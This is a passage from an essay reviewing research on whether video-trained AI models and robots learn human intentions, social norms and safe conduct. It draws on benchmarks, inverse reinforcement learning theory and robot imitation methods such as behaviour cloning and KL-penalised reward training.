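*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) describes a related test using cartoons of two shapes that help, hinder or ignore each other, and the study has since been extended to a newer video model, V-JEPA 2.1. The researchers trained a probe on 400 labelled cartoons to tell friendly, neutral and adversarial encounters apart. With a small version of V-JEPA 2.1, the probe got 55% of 100 new cartoons right, where guessing would get 33% and people agree with one another about 83% of the time. So the model's representations contain some information about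 helping and hindering, even though it learned from film of real scenes and these cartoons have no faces or bodies. However, the probe may be detecting little more than whether the shapes approach or collide.

### One second ahead in the kitchen

The strongest evidence about real people comes from the cooking test mentioned earlier, which measures how often a model's top five guesses include what a cook does one second later. The data are 100 hours of video from 45 kitchens, filmed from the cook's point of view. Annotators used 3,568 action labels, each a verb and a noun. Assran and colleagues gave their probe the codes for the clip so far and the predictor's estimate of the code for the next moment.

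V-JEPA 2 learned from video with no text, yet it predicted what a cook was about to do better than two systems built on large language models and designed for the task. It scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the better of the two. Its score rose with the size of its encoder, from 32.7% with 300 million parameters to 38.0% with a billion.

Some of the model's mistakes are reasonable. Before the cook washed the sink, the model's other guesses included turning on the water. In another clip, it predicted that the cook would put down a package of spices, but the package was tea. Accuracy falls when the model has to predict more than a second ahead, though, and one second before an action, the hand is often already reaching. The labels also name only the action, so "wash sink" covers both someone tidying up and someone hiding a spill. V-JEPA 2 seems to represent immediate goals such as reaching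 for the tap, but this test doesn't require it to represent the person's reason for reaching.

Training on text does not guarantee success either, since a model may learn a great deal about people's intentions from text and still be poor at recognizing them in images or video. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) tested how well vision-language models could anticipate interactions from images or video of people near a robot. The best model without special training scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It worked from a single cropped image, and several larger models did worse when they had the whole video. Human annotators, however, did better with the video than with a moving stick figure.

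### Social scenes and feelings

Harm and helpfulness also depend on how people feel about what happens to them. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models with human judgements of 250 silent, three-second clips of people interacting. At least ten people had rated each clip on questions such as whether those in it faced each other, acted together or communicated, and how positive and intense the scene was. For each model, the researchers fitted a formula to predict the ratings of 200 clips from the model's codes, then tested it on the other 50.

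An image model always ranked first on spatial judgements, such as who is facing whom, but a language model ranked first on every judgement about actions, interaction or feeling. The language models' only input was one-sentence captions of the clips. Among the 30 models with the best averages, the top correlation with ratings of people acting together was 0.71 for a language model and 0.34 for an image model. For ratings of intensity, the top correlations were 0.73 and 0.39. They were close for ratings of how positive a scene was, at 0.75 and 0.72.

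These results are weak evidence that text teaches social understanding and video doesn't. People had watched the clips and written the captions, so they had done the hardest part of the work before the language model started. They were also instructed to describe the "actions and interactions", which many of the ratings are about. The eight video models had all trained on a collection of clips labelled by action, so none was a pure video predictor.

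The models ranked differently at predicting brain scans of four viewers. Video models did better than image models in several regions that respond to motion, bodies and social interaction, and no language model came first in any region. Motion evidently matters to how the brain processes these scenes, even if the video models miss much of what people report about them.

Some of the ratings may not require any concept of a mind. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) described each clip with only twelve numbers, which gave the 3D position and facing direction of the two people. These predicted the ratings almost as well as the 270 numbers needed to describe every joint in both bodies. The joint data beat 99% of the vision models at predicting whether people faced each other and 76% at predicting whether they were communicating.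 A model could therefore get a good score for "communicating" by detecting that two bodies are close together and turned toward each other. Qin and Isik expect that predicting motives and intentions would take more than these features.

Garcia and Isik added V-JEPA to the comparison. They showed 245 people the same clips, three at a time, and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 49,484 judgements. They used these judgements to work out which clips people find similar, then measured how much of that pattern of similarity each model's codes explained.

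| Model | Trained on | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | Video, no text | 5.8% |
| DINO | Images, no text | 7.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video, no text | 8.7% |
| SlowFast | Video with action labels | 8.5% |
| X3D-M | Video with action labels | 12.4% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 12.7% |
| MPNet, reading human captions | Text | 13.4% |
| Noise ceiling | | 21.3% |

The models trained without text or labels mostly rank at the bottom, but SlowFast was trained with action labels and did no better than V-JEPA 2. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues had also found no clear benefit from captions when they compared image models trained with and without them. Size may also matter. The V-JEPA 2.1 model in this test had only 86 million parameters, and judging by the kitchen scores, a larger encoder might do better.

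Garcia and Isik then adjusted fewer than 2% of each model's weights to fit the human judgements for 200 of the clips. On the 50 held-out clips, V-JEPA 2 rose to 17.2% and V-JEPA 2.1 to 16.5%, both above the best caption model. Probes for how positive a scene is, how intense it is and who dominates also improved, although the training had not included those ratings. On the cartoons of helping and hindering, V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy rose from 55% to 81%, close to human agreement.

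The two researchers conclude that social perception was already latent in the video models and that the right training signal was enough to bring it out. The cartoon result supports this conclusion, because none of the judgements concerned moving triangles. But 2% of 86 million weights is about 1.7 million, which is enough to learn something new from 24,000 training judgements. Those judgements came mostly from young students at one American university, so the adjusted model also reflects their view of which scenes are alike.

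For feelings, then, video alone seems to provide information that people still have to organise. These ratings also all describe how a scene looks to an observer, so a forced smile may be rated as very pleasant, and a model that matched the raters perfectly would make the same mistake.

### Beliefs

None of these results shows whether video models represent what people believe. Gandhi and colleagues left beliefs out of their benchmark, and Shu and colleagues left out false beliefs. In the usual test, someone puts a cup in a cupboard and leaves the room, and someone else moves the cup to the dishwasher. When the first person comes back for the cup, an observer who represents beliefs expects them to open the cupboard.

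Getting this right would improve a video model's predictions, just as inferring whether someone is about to fill or wash a cup does. But the model would have to connect the person's return to the moment they left, and the two are rarely within four seconds of each other. Longer clips would remove that obstacle, though the model would still have to track what each person had and hadn't seen. Writers often state this directly, as in the story where Linda doesn't know that David wants the same job.

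The omission matters because several concepts in the value prior depend on beliefs. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and people can't properly consent to something they have misunderstood. A video model might represent reaching, helping and even distress, but still be unable to distinguish a patient who agreed to an operation from one who signed the form thinking it was for something else.

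## What watching people reveals about norms, and what it leaves open

A video model could represent everyone's goals and beliefs and still not represent norms, the second part of the value prior. It might predict that a man will light a cigarette in a hospital corridor without representing that the people around him object. Norms aren't directly visible, so a system that learns from video has to infer them from what people do.

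### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. A carmaker might use the inverse method on recordings of good drivers, because they find it much easier to drive well than to say how many points a smooth stop is worth.

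Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic difficulty in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the person always acts in the best possible way. A reward R then fits the person's policy π if, in every situation s and for every alternative action a,

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward, according to R, from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Many rewards pass this test. One that gives zero points for everything passes whatever the person does, because both sides are zero. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly. That rules out the empty reward, but the person may still have wanted something else.

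Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change any decisions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can recover the reward by watching the same person in sufficiently different environments, as long as the person's choices are random in a particular mathematical way.

Under that condition, the observer knows how the person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without it. They describe a person as a pair, a reward R and a planner p, with p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour. "Planner" is broader here than before and covers whatever turns wants into conduct, including habits, biases and mistakes. If p is unrestricted, every reward fits every behaviour, because p could ignore the reward and still produce π. Even a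 perfect record of what someone would do in every possible situation then cannot rule out any account of what they want.

### The shopper and the trolley

Suppose a video shows a shopper in a busy car park walking an empty trolley back to the bay. Each explanation in the table below combines a reward, measured in invented points, with a planner. The last column shows what a robot that plans competently would do if an engineer gave it the same reward.

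| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Shopper, with nobody watching | Robot, with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | +3 for a clear parking space, −1 for the walk | Picks the highest score | Returns the trolley | Returns it |
| Vain | −3 for a disapproving look, −1 for the walk | Picks the highest score | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Habitual | −1 for the walk | Repeats what the shopper has always done | Returns it | Leaves it |

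Three explanations exactly predict a video of a shopper returning a trolley. In the first, a considerate shopper gets 2 points for returning it and none for leaving it. In the second, a vain shopper loses 1 point by returning it but would lose 3 by leaving it in front of other people. In the third, a shopper returns it out of habit, regardless of points.

A hidden camera in an empty car park could expose the vain shopper, but it could never tell the other two apart, because they behave identically whether or not anyone is watching. Robots built from those two shoppers' rewards would still behave differently. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes the observer already has all the hidden-camera footage, and this kind of disagreement remains. A machine in that position has no safe choice either, because whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the worst possible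 loss.

Preferring simple explanations may not rule out the odd ones, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this preference by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Suppose we reverse every sign for the considerate shopper, so that a clear space loses 3 points, the walk gains 1 and the planner picks the *lowest* score. This shopper wants to block parking spaces but always chooses the worst way to do it. The reversed version predicts the same behavior, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

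A preference for short programs may even favour the wrong explanation of a shopper's behaviour. An explanation based on habit needs only a record of what the shopper does and a trivial reward. A realistic explanation also has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The point about reversed signs is very hard to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is only one character long.

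A learner that assumes people are roughly competent will correctly infer what most shoppers want, but it will misjudge people who regularly act against their own interests, as many gamblers do. People often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. A learner trained on video would also need a source for them beyond what it observes.

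### Sanctions, apologies and flower beds

Norms are in one respect easier to infer than motives, because people often enforce them in public. The shopper's reasons for returning the trolley may be unclear, but a driver who honks at someone for abandoning one shows that at least one person disapproves.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built simulated agents that learn in this way. Each agent has access to every punishment in the group and learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. It also has a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. Norms emerged in groups of these agents, and the researchers studied when those norms made the whole group better off.

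Learning norms would be harder for a video model than for the simulated agents, because they received punishments as clearly marked events, while a sanction on film may be a raised eyebrow or a conversation that stops. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can work out a norm from a history of interactions, and reports that they have particular trouble learning from social evidence.

Punishments also don't reveal the reasons for a rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a foraging game in which some berries are poisonous, but the harm is delayed, so agents struggle to connect it with the berry. A taboo helps because other agents punish the eater. When a harmless berry was also taboo, agents learned to enforce and obey taboos faster and more reliably, probably because they got more practice.

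A taboo against eating poisonous berries and a taboo against eating harmless ones look the same to an outside observer. In both cases, an agent eats a berry and others punish it. The difference matters when someone is starving and only forbidden berries are left, since breaking the first taboo would poison them and breaking the second would save them.

Apologies also reveal norms, because the person who broke the norm acknowledges breaking it. Someone who knocks over a stranger's coffee raises both hands, fetches napkins and buys another cup, but only fetches napkins after spilling their own. Even without sound, comparing the two accidents shows that the first one wronged someone, who that person was, and roughly how to make amends.

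People's surroundings can be evidence of their norms even when nobody is in the picture. Suppose a flower bed lies across the shortest route from a bus stop to an office. If people didn't mind trampling it, each passer-by might have a 5% chance of cutting across. The chance that 100 passers-by would all leave it untouched would then be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an intact bed is strong evidence that people avoid it. A lock on a bathroom door or a line on the floor in front of a pharmacy counter gives similar evidence about privacy. But an intact flower bed doesn't show whether people avoid it out of respect for the gardener's work or only to keep their shoes clean.

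### What is common and what people approve of

Suppose 600 out of 1,000 shoppers leave their trolleys in parking spaces, and 30 of them get a dirty look. A model trained on the footage to imitate shoppers would leave its trolley 60% of the time. The evidence that people disapprove is those 30 looks, each lasting perhaps a second, and a video model that ignored them would predict the footage almost as well.

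Existing models sometimes confuse what someone else is doing with what they should do themselves. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 543 multiple-choice questions about the most appropriate next action in a first-person video and replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the scene was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and it picked the new option 51.6% of the time. When the new option came from an unrelated video, the model picked it 9.8% of the time.

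This could be confusion about roles more than a tendency to treat common behaviour as right. In one question from the researchers' own test, the viewer stands where a baseball umpire would, and a model chose to hold the bat ready. One person who took the test scored 94.5%, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66.1%. Further training on an existing set of questions and answers about first-person video made all five open models worse, and their average score fell from 29.9% to 18.2%, although they understood the scenes about as well as before. Evidently, training material doesn't teach appropriate conduct just because it is first-person.

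Strongly forbidden acts cause the opposite problem, because they hardly ever appear. If an act appears once in a million hours of footage, the 1.7 million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2.1 would contain it about twice. A model also can't treat rarity as a sign that an act is forbidden. People on film rarely open a stranger's post or walk backwards to the bank, but only opening the post wrongs somebody.

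Rights are even harder to see, since people have them whether or not they use them. On film, a monk in his cell may look much like a prisoner in his, even though the monk is free to leave.

### What cameras miss

Recordings are a biased sample of life. People film weddings more often than divorces, and they rarely film in bedrooms or confessionals, or during family arguments about money. A model trained on these recordings will have little evidence about how people expect each other to handle intimacy and secrets. Many of the people on film also know they are being filmed. The vain shopper behaves like the considerate one when watched, so more footage of this kind won't help to tell them apart.

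Scripted television has its own skew. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 15-second clips from eight American and Chinese series. A language model that can process video proposed a norm for each clip and judged whether the characters kept it, and people from the relevant culture corrected its answers. Television mostly shows people keeping norms. Comedies supplied some of the violations, but characters still kept the norm in 63.7% of the American examples in the final test and 82.9% of the Chinese ones. Rudeness in sitcoms also draws laughter, which is a poor guide to how people in a real office would react.

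Recorded speech would restore much of what silent video loses. "Don't, he's asleep" gives both a rule and the reason for it. If people talked throughout V-JEPA 2.1's 134,000 hours of instructional video at 150 words a minute, the recordings would contain about 1.2 billion words, or 25 times Frank's upper limit for what a child hears by age four. But most of that speech would be about practical tasks such as fitting a tap, and people rarely explain norms that everyone present already shares.

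Varimalla and colleagues found that seven open models had more trouble citing non-verbal than spoken evidence that someone had kept or broken a norm. The models still needed the video to do well. All seven had learned language first, so the gap may partly reflect their training.

### Norm tests on first-person video

Jung and colleagues altered questions from *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping would be cooperative but keeping a distance would be safer, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first. A model has to choose the best of five actions and the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, its score fell to 22.1%. More than 70% of the models' errors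 came from reasoning badly about norms, and fewer than a quarter came from misreading the scene.

Newer models do somewhat better. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.9% on choosing actions alone, though only on a subset of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.9% on choosing actions across the full set.

The human score is less reliable than it looks. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review EgoNormia's answers. The reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer is to rake up the clippings, which can wait until the mowing is done. Rezaei and colleagues also offer a smaller set of 200 verified questions.

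Li and colleagues had models propose their own actions and support them with visible facts and reasons, then scored how closely each answer matched a set of human annotations, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the twelve models, at 0.385. When three people each chose an action for 30 of the clips, their choices scored only 0.257 for similarity to the annotated actions. All twelve models had scored higher on that measure when asked only what to do next, though on a larger set of clips. A low score can just mean that someone chose a different reasonable action, so these results don't show that the models are more reasonable than people.

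Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in *NormAct* whether models apply norms that nobody mentions. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary tasks in 550 simulated scenes, where the models could succeed politely or rudely. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Stating the rule raised compliance to 63.8%. In some of the failures, the models may have known the norm but not followed it.

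Other failures occurred because the model didn't connect the norm with the picture. When the researchers described the relevant objects and their positions in words, without stating any rule, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms from a large written collection raised compliance only to 24.5%. The model apparently already knew the norms, presumably from text, but often failed to notice when what it saw made them relevant. A model trained only on video could have the opposite weakness, noticing a wet floor or people waiting without knowing the norm that applies.

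The newest of these tests, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *AIRIS*, evaluates 45 models with 8,000 questions about 357 first-person clips. In the main results, the best score for judging whether people in a finished encounter had followed etiquette was 0.923 out of 1, but the best for detecting violations was 0.589. Violations are rare in the clips, so a model may do well on the first measure by assuming that people behave properly. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report human scores alongside their models' scores.

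All the models in these tests had read a great deal of text, and needed it to understand the questions, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can learn from video alone. Researchers could test a model trained only on video by comparing its prediction error on two clips that begin identically, with a man pushing into a queue. In one, the people behind him protest, and in the other they smile and make room. If the model has learned the norm, its error should be higher when they smile. A single clip of the man pushing in wouldn't be enough, because a high error might only mean that this is rare.

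### Words are ambiguous too

Someone who favours training on video could reply that text has the same problems. People lie about what they want, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the phrasing of a question can influence their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Their proof also applies to speech, because talking is a kind of behaviour. A shopper who wants to block parking spaces but always does the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite of what she wants.

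This reply is right about motives, since reading cannot prove what someone wants. But text is still much better evidence of norms than silent video. Writers constantly judge who meant well, who made an honest mistake and who should have known better. These judgements express the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a network has to reproduce the judgements to predict the text. A network that predicts silent video can learn only from the effects of those assumptions on what people do.

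Text is also skewed, often in the opposite direction from television. People have more reason to write about a broken promise than a kept one, so a model trained only on text might overestimate how often people break them. Footage can correct such errors. For example, if everyone online claims to return their trolleys, an hour of video from a car park will show how many people there actually do.

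Insincere statements are also better evidence of norms than of motives. If asked why they had returned the trolley, the vain shopper would probably say that other people need the space. That would be a lie, but it would accurately show what people think a shopper ought to care about.

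## Human demonstrations and videos as a prior for robots

Footage also records how people move, and engineers who train robots on it are usually more interested in those movements than in people's manners. They use it to give a robot a *behavioural prior*, a tendency to act as people do, which they can then build on with rewards for particular tasks. The four main ways to create this prior differ in what someone has to record and in how tightly the human examples constrain the robot later.

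### Cloning recorded actions

*Behaviour cloning* needs demonstrations in which each camera image o comes with the action a that a person chose, often by steering the robot remotely. Training lowers

L = average of −log π(a | o)

which makes the policy π give a high probability to whatever the person did. The result is an imitator.

The best-known failure of learning from demonstrations is drift. A small error puts the robot in a position the demonstrations don't cover, so its next action is more of a guess, and the errors grow. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia et al., 2026) describes a trial that may be an example. A robot running π0.5 had to put a gift in a box. It grasped the gift, but gradually loosened its grip, dropped the gift, and still failed after several more attempts.

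Clones can also exaggerate human pauses. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, cloned people playing the building game Minecraft. Players press nothing 35% of the time, perhaps because they are waiting for something to finish or have stepped away. Early clones often pressed nothing more than 95% of the time. After the researchers deleted pauses from the data, the clones got more done.

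That makes sense in a game, but being courteous often means doing nothing. Someone waiting for another person to finish at the sink moves no more than someone daydreaming. Zhou and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether first-person clips contained meaningful actions, and dropped robot recordings in which nothing moved. Filters like these can remove considerate behaviour before training starts.

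### Labelling video that has no actions

Most video of people comes without a record of their actions. VPT, an OpenAI project, used an inverse dynamics model to infer the missing actions, as FDM-1 later did for screen recordings. The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and kept 70,000 hours of clean footage. They also paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not seen. The researchers then used it to label the 70,000 hours of web video, and trained an ordinary behavioral cloning model on the labelled video.

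The clone could fell trees, swim and hunt animals. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also took rare items from chests in villages, and raided villages more often after further training on recordings of contractors building houses. Minecraft players consider raiding normal, but Baker and colleagues warn that the method could copy inappropriate behaviour as it spreads to other fields.

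The labels cover keys and mouse movements only, so they give no hint of why a player did something.

### Rewarding movement that looks human

The third method puts human behaviour into the reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, did this for simulated characters with *adversarial motion priors*. The input is a collection of motion clips, each a sequence of body poses. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the recorded motion from the character's own. The character earns a style reward when the discriminator takes its motion for a recording, and a separate task reward for getting the job done. In the version that Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, use, the style reward is

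r = −log(1 − D)

where D is the probability, according to the discriminator, that the motion is real. A motion that the discriminator can't place either way (D = 0.5) earns 0.69 points, and a convincing one (D = 0.9) earns 2.3.

The task reward determines what the character does, and the style reward determines how it moves. Peng and colleagues trained one of their characters to walk up to a target and punch it. The style reward makes the punch look natural, and it would do the same for a handshake. A discriminator whose only input is body poses also has no information about what the character is holding.

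This method can fail if the discriminator gets so good that it rejects everything, which leaves the character with no useful reward. It can also fail because, as Mo and colleagues point out, the prior scores motions on whether they are plausible in general, not on whether they suit the situation. They address this by giving more weight to recorded motions that resemble those that earned more reward than expected in similar situations. This improved performance on all five of their simulated tasks, which include dodging a ball. But it treats a motion as suitable when it helps with the task, so a slow approach toward a frail person would gain weight only if the task already rewarded it.

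A video model can replace the discriminator. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict videos of skilled behaviour, then rewarded an agent for making its own video predictable:

r = log p(next frame | past frames)

The method, called VIPER, also gives agents a bonus for exploring. Agents learned 28 simulated tasks this way, without action labels or a task reward. However, the skilled behaviour in the videos came from trained agents and motion planners, not from people.

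Maximising probability also differs from behaving typically. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of flipping a coin 1,000 times when it lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, though it would almost never occur. Under VIPER's formula, all heads would earn about −511 points and a typical sequence about −673. Similarly, the most predictable video is often one in which nothing happens. On some robot tasks, VIPER agents rarely moved until the researchers trained the video model on every fourth frame, which made movement stand out more.

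The researchers also warn that an agent may come to prefer situations that the video model can easily predict. People are among the least predictable things in a kitchen, so a robot with this reward might learn to keep away from them, which would be safe but would make it a poor assistant.

### Penalising distance from human behaviour

The fourth method trains a policy by reward but charges it for departing from a clone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), describes a Minecraft agent from Google DeepMind called Dreamer 4, which learns in three phases:

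1. A world model learns to predict the game from 2,541 hours of recorded play.
2. A policy learns to clone the players, and another part of the network learns to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron.
3. The program freezes a copy of the cloned policy. The original then practises inside the world model, where training raises its predicted reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy.

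The penalty is 0.3 × KL(π‖p), where p is the frozen clone, π is the policy in training, and

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

This *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours actions that p considers unlikely.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games without ever practising in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a clone built on a vision-language model. Practice gave the largest improvement over cloning at the hardest steps. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, as with the door-holding robot.

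### What robots had learned from human video by late 2026

Real robots can now learn new skills from human video. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this at Physical Intelligence, which makes the robot model π0.5, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while repeating a household job for three to five hours in total. Software reconstructed the paths of their hands. The researchers then trained π0.5 on an equal mix of these recordings and recordings of robots doing similar jobs.

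| Job | What only the human recordings showed | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Egg sorting is the closest example here to learning a norm. In the robot recordings, eggs went into cartons in no particular order, but the people in the human recordings sorted them by colour, and the robot learned to do the same. A few hours of human video can therefore teach a robot an arbitrary convention, though the human recordings helped only when the model had already trained on varied robot data. This is not evidence about agents trained on little text, because π0.5 starts from a vision-language model and the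 recordings carried written labels for each step. *π0.7* (2026) introduces a newer model from Physical Intelligence.

Other groups have used far more video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a robot model at NVIDIA on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, factories and schools. This includes Apple's EgoDex collection, for which Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoDex*, recorded 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as folding laundry. NVIDIA's model learned to predict people's wrist and finger movements. Its error on new video followed a simple rule:

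error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours of video, but D must be in thousands of hours, since the error would otherwise be negative at 20,000. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. After further training on robot demonstrations of each task, the robots' average task completion score also rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

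*World action models* predict video and actions together. SWAM, from November 2026, starts from a video generator and adds a part that outputs robot movements. Its training data come to about 47,000 hours:

- 11,000 hours of general video
- 11,000 hours of first-person video
- 15,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers that resemble a robot's
- 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations

Every clip trains the video part, and clips with valid action labels also train the movement part. The general and first-person videos have written descriptions, so SWAM is not a text-light system either.

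Zhou and colleagues trained SWAM further on 50 simulated tasks in tidy scenes. It succeeded in 88.10% of trials in similar scenes and 61.56% in scenes with different lighting, clutter, backgrounds, table heights and camera positions. On real robots folding towels, stacking cups and boxing gifts, it succeeded in 40.00% of trials with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, compared with 23.33% for the next best model.

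SWAM's collection may already be small, since *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) cites a study whose title claims a scaling law for a million hours.

### What the scores leave out

The robot studies described here measured task success, such as whether eggs ended up in the right carton. None measured courtesy, caution around people or compliance with norms. NormAct did measure compliance with norms, but it tested language models in simulated scenes, not cloned robot policies.

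In one EgoScale task, the robot picks up a syringe, draws liquid from one tube, injects it into another and throws the syringe away. It earns points for aiming at each tube and moving the plunger, but none for keeping the needle away from anyone nearby. The last tenth of a point is for putting the syringe in the bin, which is a safety norm of a kind, but the robot's instructions explicitly ask for it.

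The training targets are also narrow. NVIDIA's model is trained to reproduce wrist and finger movements, but not a glance to check that someone is ready or a quick "got it?" Kareer and colleagues could not reliably tell from video how far a person's hand was open, so they used only robot data to teach their robot when to open its gripper.

This matters when a robot hands someone an object, because letting go is the riskiest moment. If the robot lets go too early, the object falls, and if it holds on too long, the robot and the person pull against each other, which could cut the person if the object is a knife.

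### Handing someone a knife

Suppose a kitchen robot learns from recordings of cooks, who pass a knife handle-first 97% of the time. The egg result suggests that the robot could pick up this habit. A cloned policy would then pass the knife handle-first to almost everyone, and most people would be as safe as if a careful cook had handed it to them.

Copying human movement can also make a robot cautious in other ways. Peng and colleagues note that natural motions implicitly encode safety and energy efficiency. People carry a full pan slowly and keep a blade low when they walk, and a robot that copies them will often do the same. People will also find the robot easier to anticipate, since it moves as they would.

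Suppose a four-year-old asks the robot for the knife. The cooks in the recordings passed knives to other adults, so the robot offers the child the knife, handle first. More footage may not help much, because adults mostly protect small children by keeping knives out of reach well before a child asks for one. A camera would record a kitchen in which nothing happens, and a filter might discard the clip.

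The robot in this example has learned a *manner*, or way of doing something, without the cook's *motive*, which is that no one should get cut. That motive leads the cook to turn the knife around for an adult, refuse the four-year-old, and stand beside a ten-year-old who is learning to chop carrots. In terms of the value prior, the robot is disposed to follow one norm in familiar circumstances but lacks a concept of harm that would extend it to new ones.

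A clone could in principle learn something closer to the motive. If its training covered knives, scissors, hot pans and full mugs, the simplest way to predict the cooks might be to represent which part of an object could hurt someone. Researchers could test for this by changing the danger while keeping the movement the same:

- Give the robot a knife in a rigid sheath. A cook would care less about which way it points.
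- Give it a dangerous object that was not in its training data, such as a hot soldering iron. A cook would offer the cool end.
- Replace the adult with a child-sized dummy. A cook would keep the knife.

A robot that turns the sheathed knife, offers the hot end of the iron and arms the dummy has learned only the manner.

### Why more reward training weakens the prior

Suppose the kitchen's owner gives the robot one point for each second it saves, and turning the knife around takes 1.5 seconds. How often the robot then passes the knife blade-first depends on the weight of the penalty and on the direction of the KL divergence it uses. Dreamer 4 uses KL(π‖p), which mainly penalizes the policy for doing things people rarely do. Baker and colleagues, who also trained their clone by reward, used KL(p‖π), which mainly penalizes it for no longer doing things people often do.

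With the first kind, the post-training formula from earlier applies, with β equal to one divided by the weight:

odds of blade-first = (0.03 / 0.97) × exp(1.5 / weight)

The same calculation for the second kind gives the last column below.

| Weight of the penalty | Blade-first, with Dreamer 4's kind of penalty | Blade-first, with VPT's kind of penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 68% |
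| 0.3 | 82% | 81% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% | 94% |

These invented numbers illustrate how each penalty can fail. Dreamer 4's type of penalty lets the robot settle on the careless 3% of human behaviour, because people did behave that way, but it protects much better against things people almost never do.

The table describes this type of penalty in general, not Dreamer 4 specifically. Dreamer 4's training counts only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. In a kitchen, saving a tenth of a second could therefore push a robot away from the human habit as strongly as saving ten seconds.

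Developers also have reasons to lower the weight. Baker and colleagues found that a high weight kept their agent from earning reward and a low one let it forget useful skills, so they started at 0.2 and multiplied the weight by 0.9995 after each round of training, which halves it about every 1,400 rounds. They write that this guarantees the policy can eventually maximise the reward, "regardless of how different its behavior has to be".

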